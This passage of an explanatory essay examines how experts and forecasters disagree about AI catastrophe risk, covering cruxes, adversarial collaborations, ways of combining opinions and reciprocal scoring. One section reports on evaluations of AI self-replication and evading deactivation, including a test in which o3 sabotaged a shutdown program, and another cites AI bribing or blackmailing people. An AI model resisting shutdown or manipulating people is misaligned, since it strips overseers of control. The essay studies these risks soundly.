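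The institute calls the question a convergent crux when the value is positive and a divergent crux when it is negative, which means the two people can expect to end up further apart. But the combined probability is a compromise that neither person believes. Bob is 99% sure that AGI isn't coming, so he expects the answer to widen the gap slightly.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design questions or tests to distinguish between their views. Each side must first describe the other's position in a way the other accepts. Before seeing any data, they then agree on what kinds of result should shift each side's view, often with a neutral umpire to enforce the agreement. In scientific projects, they usually also register their predictions publicly and promise to publish whatever they find. Kahneman and Klein's study of expert intuition was an adversarial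 collaboration.

Neuroscientists used this method to test two theories of consciousness, and the Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts combine information, and its supporters expect to find the relevant activity mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a large part.

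The researchers showed images such as faces and letters to 256 people while recording their brain activity. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as an image was visible. The activity lasted, but the researchers did not find the predicted synchronisation. Supporters of workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing.

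Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of the brain to detect the synchronisation. Workspace supporters suggested that participants may not have been attending to the moment the image disappeared. The argument had become more bitter after the first results came out in 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

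Such explanations may be correct, but they greatly weaken the test. Suppose a theory's supporters say that a burst has a 95% chance of appearing if they are right and 10% if they are wrong. If no burst appears, the evidence is 18 to 1 against the theory. If they decide afterwards that the experiment would have missed half of all bursts, the ratio falls below 2 to 1. Opponents can prevent some of this by estimating, before the experiment is run, how likely it is to miss the effect.

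The search for a shared test can also lead opponents away from what matters most to them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a different collaboration on consciousness, explains that some theories predict the result of a given experiment only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction. The experiments for which every theory makes a prediction may also concern peripheral matters.

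Scholars who take part in these projects rarely abandon their original theory. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, and 24% reported no change. Another 41% said it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each side's idea holds. That is useful progress, but someone who must act soon may still not know which side to believe.

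### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

The AI-risk study followed the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Critics suggested that the participants had not engaged enough, or that nobody had argued the case for AI risk well.

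The institute therefore recruited 22 people for a more intensive project in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants included AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

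Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of the best into questions for participants to forecast in about ten minutes each, then asked them to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

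The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. This small change had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to AI, which had grown after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. By the end, the two groups' ranges nearly met, with the highest sceptic at 2% and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4%.

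Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the persistent disagreement:

- The groups did not engage with or understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
- They disagreed about matters much broader than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

The study provides moderate evidence against the first explanation. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about its own views. For instance, the concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants considered alignment an unsolved technical problem. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can repeat an argument without seeing why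 others find it persuasive.

### What would change each group's mind

The second explanation accounted for little of the disagreement. The table gives each group's median forecast for each of six events by 2030, and its median estimates of the risk of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
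|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds a set of dangerous AI capabilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
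| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The groups had very different cruxes. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment, while many sceptics wanted evidence of technology that could kill everyone or of AI systems that seek power in practice. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their views most if superforecasters became more worried, but the median sceptic would ignore a change of view among alignment researchers. Participants probably trusted their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, rather than intending just to copy them.

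The strongest divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. They probably won't, in which case the concerned group will become more worried and the sceptics' views won't change.

Some popular topics hardly affected people's estimates. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Participants also disagreed about what global economic growth above 15% in a single year would mean. Ten thought it would mean more risk, because such powerful AI could be dangerous, and eight thought it would mean less, because people would evidently have kept the AI under control.

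In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution (described in Todd's review) to the Millennium problem on fluid flow, so the answer to the question about famous mathematical problems is effectively yes. The sceptics had given a yes twice the probability that the concerned group did, so the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. But as the table shows, neither group thought the answer would matter much.

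The best convergent crux was the question about METR, then called ARC Evals. It was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use to represent the whole group, one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%:

| | Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
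|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Concerned participant | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

If evaluators find the capabilities, the gap will grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If they don't, it will shrink to about 19. The combined probability of finding them is 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than today. On the institute's logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, mainly because the concerned participant would be reassured if evaluators didn't find the capabilities by 2030.

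### Why one question rarely settles a large disagreement

The institute remarks that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. This is a good rule of thumb, but two people can agree completely about what an event would mean and still disagree strongly because one expects it and the other doesn't.

But that would require a very large disagreement about the near future. Suppose both our experts would put the risk at 50% if some event happened by 2030 and at 0.1% if it didn't. The concerned expert must then give the event a 40% chance to arrive at her present 20%, while the sceptic must give it 0.04%, a thousand times less, to arrive at his 0.12%. In the study, the two groups' median forecasts for an event never differed by more than a factor of 45.

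A sceptic with a very low estimate of the risk must also think he is unlikely to see evidence that would raise it many times over. If he puts the risk at 0.1%, he can't consistently think he has more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise his estimate to 1%. A 20% chance would already put his estimate at 0.2% or more. The concerned expert can therefore reasonably ask him to name such evidence and say how unlikely he thinks it is.

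Several questions together might reduce the disagreement more than a single question would. If ten questions each removed 5% of the disagreement that remained, about 60% of it would be left. The institute did not ask participants how they would respond to combinations of events. The answers to the questions would probably be correlated, since an AI system that can copy itself is also more likely to be able to write better AI.

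People may also react differently than they predict. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response. Their answers about the two AI disasters changed direction when they had more time to think. In ten-minute forecasts, the median participant said such disasters would raise the risk to 37%, but in the hour-long version the median was 17%, below the group's usual estimate. These stated reactions can help people decide what to discuss, but we can't yet treat them as commitments.

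### Whether AI has met the dangerous-capabilities crux

To count as a yes, METR or a project with similar aims must conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can do all of the following:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without direct human help
- effectively acquire resources
- "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'"

They must demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or in a close simulation. The evaluators decide what counts as effective. If relevant projects disagree, a panel of experts tries to determine what most of them believe.

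By 2025, researchers had found parts of this. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could perform many of the tasks involved in copying themselves, such as renting computers online, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep their copies running. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a program meant to shut it down, but this was in an artificial test, which is very different from a system on the open internet evading people who are trying to stop it. In August, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by surviving and spreading on its own.

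None of these findings meets the condition, because no evaluator concluded that one generation of models had all three abilities. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2025, so those results do not show what the best ones can do now. Anyone who claims that the answer is already yes should name the evaluator and show that its conclusion covers each part of the condition. A story about an AI system that copied a file or ignored a command would not be enough.

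Participants could also interpret a yes in different ways. One sceptic pointed out that models might have the abilities "only barely", and that the answer could be yes without any model harming anyone. Some concerned participants would be reassured by a yes, because evaluators would have discovered the danger in time for governments to respond. If the answer were yes and both groups followed their median forecasts, the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, while the concerned group's would stay at 25%.

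### Agreement over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more support for the explanation that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

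Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. AI might struggle with a few important tasks for a long time, as self-driving cars had. Machines might take much longer to master physical work than mental work, and societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. The concerned group replied that an AI system wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people, and that AI able to do research would quickly produce better AI.

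Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are also separate medians, so they do not add up exactly.) The estimates for the whole thousand years are surprisingly close, partly because they cover a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the deadline for those outcomes by more than 900 years reduced the ratio to 1.3.

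Even so, these answers clarify the sceptics' position. They see danger in advanced AI, but expect most of it to come later and to leave survivors. Several said even a 1% risk was high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Sceptics and concerned people might therefore agree on some precautions but disagree about how soon they are needed.

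### Trust in long arguments

The groups also seemed to disagree about how to predict unprecedented events. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They pointed out that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and distrusted arguments that rely on several steps of theory without direct evidence. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. They thought people would survive alongside machines much more capable than themselves only if many things went right.

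Both sides accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Sceptics think it is the claim that AI will kill everyone after humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants think it is the claim that people will remain safe once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth.

Each side knows that its own method can fail. Many elaborate predictions of upheaval never came true, and many sudden changes could not have been predicted from past averages. A fair comparison of the two methods would require a large set of past forecasts about new technologies, some based mainly on theory and others on how often similar things had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments tend to forecast better or worse. Such a study might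 help a listener more than another eight weeks of debate about AI.

The study also had only 11 people in each group, so most questions could easily have ranked differently with other participants. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines than the other group, differences that had nothing to do with the arguments. We can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from personality, training or social circles.

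### Searching for better questions

Two people may fail to find a good crux because they didn't search well. The institute has also tried a method called conditional trees, which starts with interviews. An expert proposes an event that would greatly change their estimate of the risk, then imagines that the event has happened and proposes what to look for next. The result is a branching set of possible futures, with a probability for each branch.

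Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of human extinction. The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Metaculus later opened four of the most informative near-term questions to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024).

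Popular questions may be informative about other things, and a question nine times as informative as a popular one may still be only slightly informative. The comparison also relies on what eight forecasters said they would learn from the answers, which may differ from how well the answers predict catastrophe. But it suggests that many of the AI questions people already forecast were not chosen with this dispute in mind, and that careful interviews can produce better ones.

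Researchers can also ask what people would predict if a test that nobody has run yet gave a particular result. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, given several hypothetical evaluation results. Such questions separate people who expect different results from people who would interpret the same result differently. Better evaluations could help the first group agree, but not the second.

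AI systems can now help opponents design the tests. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues described using language models in a dispute about how people perceive crowds (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Earlier research had found that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the group is also a minority where they live.

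The models extracted each camp's claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers refined these into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. Participants exaggerated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

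Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration that used no AI, so we don't know how much the models contributed. The dispute was also much easier to test than one about the year 2100. For a hard-to-test question, AI might be more useful for finding cruxes. It could propose thousands of events instead of 250 and check whether each person's probabilities are consistent. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can also serve as an impartial observer, but in a dispute about the dangers of AI, at least one side may doubt its impartiality. Each opponent could choose a different company's model, and they could keep only the questions that both agree to answer after reading the exact wording.

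## What can be learned from the experts' opinions alone

Sometimes a listener has only the experts' opinions to go on, because the outcome won't be known in time, neither expert has a relevant track record, and the listener cannot follow the arguments. The opinions are still evidence, because what competent people believe depends partly on the facts. Philosophers have mostly asked how much weight someone already in the dispute should give this evidence.

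### When two equals disagree

In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most people think that neither friend should now trust her own figure more than the other's. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, generalises this into the equal-weight view, which is that you should give the conclusions of an epistemic peer the same weight as your own. A peer, in his sense, is someone you consider as likely as yourself to be right about the question. The argument runs as follows:

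1. Before we compared answers, I thought that if we disagreed, my friend would be as likely to be right as I would.
2. The fact that we disagree does not show which of us made the mistake.
3. I should therefore still think she is as likely to be right as I am.

Elga defends the second step by asking what would happen without it. Suppose I could give my own answer a 70% chance of being right each time another person and I disagreed about a bill. After 100 disagreements, I could conclude, without checking any of the bills, that the other person had made about 70 of the mistakes and that I was better at arithmetic.

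The view seems to imply that we should suspend judgment on almost every interesting question, since our intelligent friends disagree about them. Elga replies that people in large disputes rarely consider each other peers. The concerned expert and the sceptic also disagree about AI companies, governments and the value of theoretical arguments, so each may have expected the other to be wrong about catastrophe too. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion, but it means the view offers little guidance in the disputes where people most want advice.

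As Weatherson points out, able philosophers reject equal weight, so anyone who follows it should apparently lose confidence in it. David Christensen replies in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) that many plausible principles undermine themselves in this way. If so, the objection is a puzzle for everyone and not a special reason to reject equal weight.

Christensen's Independence principle, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, requires people to judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning behind their own view of the disputed question. Otherwise the first friend could say, "The answer is $43, so she must have made a mistake, and I can ignore her." *From Independence to Conciliationism* describes the principle as a way to prevent such question-begging dismissals.

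But in a large dispute, setting aside the disputed reasoning can leave almost nothing to judge by. The concerned expert may distrust the sceptic because he dismisses long theoretical arguments, but the value of those arguments is part of what they disagree about. Once she sets that question aside, she may have no reason to think she is the better judge, which suggests she should move towards his view, but also no reason to think he is as good a judge as she is, which suggests she need not. She cannot decide between these using Independence alone. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to the principle and proposes a revised version.

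Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that people who give each other's opinions equal weight disregard the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%, but Alice says 70% and Bob says 90%. If they split the difference, they will both say 80%, which would be reasonable on the equal-weight view although nothing in the evidence supports it. If Alice had correctly said 10%, she would still have to move as far toward Bob's answer as he moved toward hers. On Kelly's total-evidence view, what each should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that they disagree.

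Kelly is surely right that two bad judgments do not add up to a good one. But Alice and Bob both think they have read the evidence correctly, so telling whichever of them is right to concede less will not change what either does. The total-evidence view may describe what a perfect reasoner would believe, but it gives little help to someone unsure of their own reasoning. *More hope for conciliationism* argues that if evidence of people's own fallibility should affect their other beliefs at all, they probably should move towards their peers' views, though philosophers still dispute whether it should.

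### What changes for an outsider

A listener with no opinion avoids most of these difficulties. She has no reasoning of her own to set aside, so she already meets Christensen's requirement. She cannot assess the original evidence that Kelly wants people to remember, so the experts' opinions are most of what she has. All three views then lead to similar advice, which is to weigh each opinion by how reliable she thinks the expert is. However, if both experts have misread the evidence, she will be wrong too.

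She might instead choose one expert and believe whatever that person says. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this treating an expert as an authority, whose word replaces the listener's own reasons. In support of this approach, Lackey describes an experiment in which people and rats predicted whether a green or a red light would flash next. The light was green 75% of the time. The rats always chose green, so they were right 75% of the time. People chose green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes a person right only 62.5% of the time. A listener who sometimes overrules a more reliable source loses accuracy in the same way.

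But the listener must first know which source is more reliable, and Lackey thinks finding this out may be hopeless when two experts disagree about a whole framework of related questions. A member of a cult could also use the argument to justify believing the cult's leader. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose testimony the listener weighs with everything else she knows. A listener can have two advisers who disagree, but she then needs a way to combine their advice.

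### Several ways to split the difference

The average of the concerned expert's 20% and the sceptic's 0.12% is about 10%. We could also average their odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives the geometric mean:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

This is a probability of about 1.7%. A third method is to multiply the strength of the two experts' evidence, as Alice and Bob did under the conditions of Aumann's theorem. If both experts started from the same prior, the formula is

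combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds / prior odds

| Method | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10% | One expert has the right probability, and the listener cannot tell which |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | Both have the same evidence, and each has misjudged its strength |
| Multiply the evidence, prior of 50% | 0.03% | They have separate evidence and the same prior |
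| Multiply the evidence, prior of 1% | 2.9% | As above |
| Multiply the evidence, prior of 0.1% | 23% | As above |

With a plain average, the listener must be almost certain that the concerned expert is wrong for her estimate to be close to the sceptic's. If she gives the sceptic a 90% chance of having the right probability, her estimate should be 2.1%. Even at 99%, it should be 0.3%, more than twice his figure. The sceptic's exact figure hardly affects the average, which would still be about 10% if he had said 0.0012%.

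The geometric mean is very sensitive to very small estimates. If the sceptic divided his estimate by 100, the result would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%, and if he said zero, the result would be zero however worried the other expert was. This method is therefore a poor choice when someone may have given a tiny number without much thought.

The geometric mean handles new evidence better than plain averaging does. Suppose both experts see evidence that they agree is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 15%, whether we do it before or after they update. Plain averaging gives 53% if we average first and 36% if they update first, although the listener has learned the same things. In *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, Wilson criticises Elga's mathematical version of equal weight for a similar dependence on order.

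Multiplication can give a result outside the range of the two opinions. If both experts started at 50%, each has seen strong evidence against catastrophe, and together they have more reason for doubt than either has alone. If both started at 0.1%, the sceptic has seen almost no evidence either way and the concerned expert has seen strong evidence of danger, so the result is above 20%.

The people our two experts represent had read the same material and argued for eight weeks, so their evidence overlapped a great deal. They probably also had different priors. Multiplication is therefore the wrong method here, but choosing between 10% and 1.7% is harder. The choice depends on whether the listener thinks one side is right or both have misjudged the same evidence, and a listener who cannot follow the arguments has little basis for deciding. However, she does not have to choose if she would act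 the same way at either probability.

### Counting heads when experts listen to one another

Siding with the majority can fail even when there are many experts on each side. In Goldman's example, disciples agree with their teacher whether she is right or wrong, so their agreement is no further evidence that she is right. Siding with the majority can also fail when every expert has their own evidence and uses it sensibly.

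Suppose 100 experts answer yes or no, one after another, in public. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also hears the earlier answers and gives the answer that seems more likely, relying on their own evidence if the two seem equally likely. As soon as one answer leads by two, the lead outweighs any one expert's private evidence, so every later expert repeats the leading answer. There is a 16% chance that almost all the experts will agree on the wrong answer. If they had written down their answers privately, the chance of a wrong majority would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

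The near-unanimous answer has a likelihood ratio of only 5.4, the same as agreement between two independent experts. Economists call this an information cascade, in which later experts follow earlier ones. The problem is less severe when experts give probabilities and reasons, which reveal more of their evidence than a yes or no does. A listener can also ask what each expert thought before hearing from the others.

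In a 2018 discussion, Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how far people should defer to experts. Lewis thought people should move towards an idealised expert consensus and give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed. Habryka warned that if everybody did this carelessly, it would cause cascades like those in market panics.

Lewis admitted that people can choose their experts to get the answer they want. Most people in the world believe in God, but philosophers generally don't. Philosophers of religion, at least in the United States, mostly do, although religious people may be more likely to enter that field. Someone could defer to whichever of these groups agrees with them. They can avoid this by deciding which group counts as the experts before finding out what each group believes.

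### Answers that are more popular than expected

The majority can be wrong even when people answer independently, if many of them share the same misleading evidence. The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec and colleagues found a way to correct for this by asking each person both what they think and what they expect others to say.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Sixty-five say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they predict that 80% of people will say yes. The other 35 say no, but they know that many people get this wrong, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is that 76.5% will say yes and 23.5% will say no. Since 35% actually say no, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though it lost the vote.

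To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65% say yes when it isn't. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict a yes vote between 65% and 90%. The actual vote is 65%, which is lower than the average prediction, so comparing the two shows that the right answer is no.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum uses the same idea to reward honest answers when nobody knows the truth. Part of each person's score is

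ln(share who gave the same answer / share that people predicted)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, here about 23% for "no" and 76% for "yes". Those who said no score ln(35/23), or 0.42, and those who said yes score ln(65/76), or −0.16. The other part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

The first part encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no will expect "no" to be more common than other people predict, so they will expect an honest answer to earn more than a false one. The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior about how common each opinion is. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

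Because we assume the experts are honest, the surprisingly popular answer is more useful to us than the reward. But it works only if some people know something that others do not, and know that it is not widely known. Perhaps nobody knows anything about AI catastrophe that settles the question as firmly as "Harrisburg" does. People can also mispredict others' opinions for reasons unrelated to the truth. If worried experts mostly talk to worried colleagues, they will overestimate how many experts are worried, which will make the opposite opinion surprisingly popular even if it is wrong.

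### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues developed a method for forecasts that nobody can check. They recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the most accurate answer.

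They could also converge on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to win.

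In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method with ten questions on topics such as COVID-19, the weather and oil prices. The 1,284 participants predicted figures for 30 June. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups and told the first that their predictions would be scored against the actual figures, the second that they would be scored against superforecasters' answers, and the third that they would not be scored. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

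| Group | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against the actual figures | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Errors are given in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, and lower is better. The two scored groups were almost equally accurate, and both did better than the unscored group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people expressed their uncertainty, the group scored against the actual figures did somewhat better than the group scored against superforecasters (−0.61 versus −0.51, p = 0.03).

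This is good evidence that predicting skilled people's forecasts can make someone take a question seriously. But the superforecasters in the experiment had a direct reason to be accurate, because they were themselves competing to predict the actual figures, which would be known within weeks. On a question about 2100, the forecasters being predicted may have no such reason.

Karger and colleagues also had two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimate how various government policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams' estimates converged, and the researchers think the resulting policy recommendations look good in hindsight. Convergence alone would not show that the recommendations were good, because the method rewards matching estimates whether or not they are accurate.

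### Why the method can reward conformity

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If her score depends on the squared distance from that median, she can expect to score best by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that if the others have strong records, she has little reason to expect them to be biased. That is reasonable for questions like the ones on which they earned those records, but she may respect their records and still think they are wrong about AI catastrophe.

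The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that none will is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found it might as well use it. But the article will affect the other team's median only if whoever finds it also persuades many teammates that it matters. Disputes about AI often involve arguments that everyone has heard but only some people find convincing. A forecaster who finds one convincing may expect the other team to ignore it, in which case she can expect a better score if she ignores it too.

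The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that people who were better at predicting others saw less danger. These are the median estimates for 2100:

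| Group | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts best at predicting others | 3% | 0.24% |

"Extinction" here includes a fall in the population to below 5,000, and "best" means the top fifth. If people who are better at predicting others also tend to be better at predicting the future, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar mentions evidence of this link for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for long-range ones. Also, the most accurate fifth of the AI experts was only five people.

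Superforecasters may have done better partly because they already knew what their peers thought. They beat the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters' views, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' views. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

The result could also arise because people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the true median estimate is 0.4%, and everyone's guess at it falls halfway between 0.4% and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 0.1% will be wrong by 0.15 percentage points, and someone whose estimate is 20% will be wrong by almost ten. If we measure errors in percentage points, people with low estimates will look much better at predicting others' estimates, but this doesn't show that they know more about AI.

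In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They also gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits with people looking for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. But someone with a sound argument might also overestimate how many people it would persuade. Accuracy on resolved questions is a more direct test, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that neither side has been more accurate so far. For now, the low estimates from the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts are at most weak evidence that the risk is low.

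### The panel's 23% chance of rapid progress

Answers about what other people will say are easy to mistake for the speaker's own beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake in 2025 with its panel's 23% figure for rapid AI progress, which was a forecast of the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows that such a forecast can differ greatly from what the forecaster believes.

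Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. She also expects about 85% of panellists to choose it in the first case and 20% in the second. With these figures, which are close to titotal's, the same expert should give quite different answers to questions that sound alike:

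| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the penalty is the squared error? | 35% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the penalty is the size of the error? | 20% |

The institute asked the third question, described the second in a footnote, and reported the answers in its main text as if it had asked the first. The panellists may also have been confused by the question, which took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the possible futures. One superforecaster later said he had misread it. Nobody knows how many others did, so correcting the report would not reveal what the panellists believed about rapid progress.

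The institute asked the question this way because, even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress has been rapid, anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give useful information about what the others will say.

But one number cannot show both what someone believes about AI and how much they trust the panel. titotal therefore suggests first asking people directly how likely they think rapid progress is. The institute could then ask separately what they expect the panel to say, and how many panellists they think would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid.

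## A dispute over AI alignment worked through

AI companies use a fairly small set of techniques to make their models behave well. They train a model on examples of good conduct, reward it when graders approve of its answers, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The dispute is over whether these techniques will keep working on much more capable models. This is hard to test because such models don't exist yet, and if the techniques fail on one of them, it may be too late to try other techniques. Forecasts of AI progress don't help much, because people who agree on when AI will reach each level of capability can still disagree about alignment.

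### The pessimists, an optimist and his colleague

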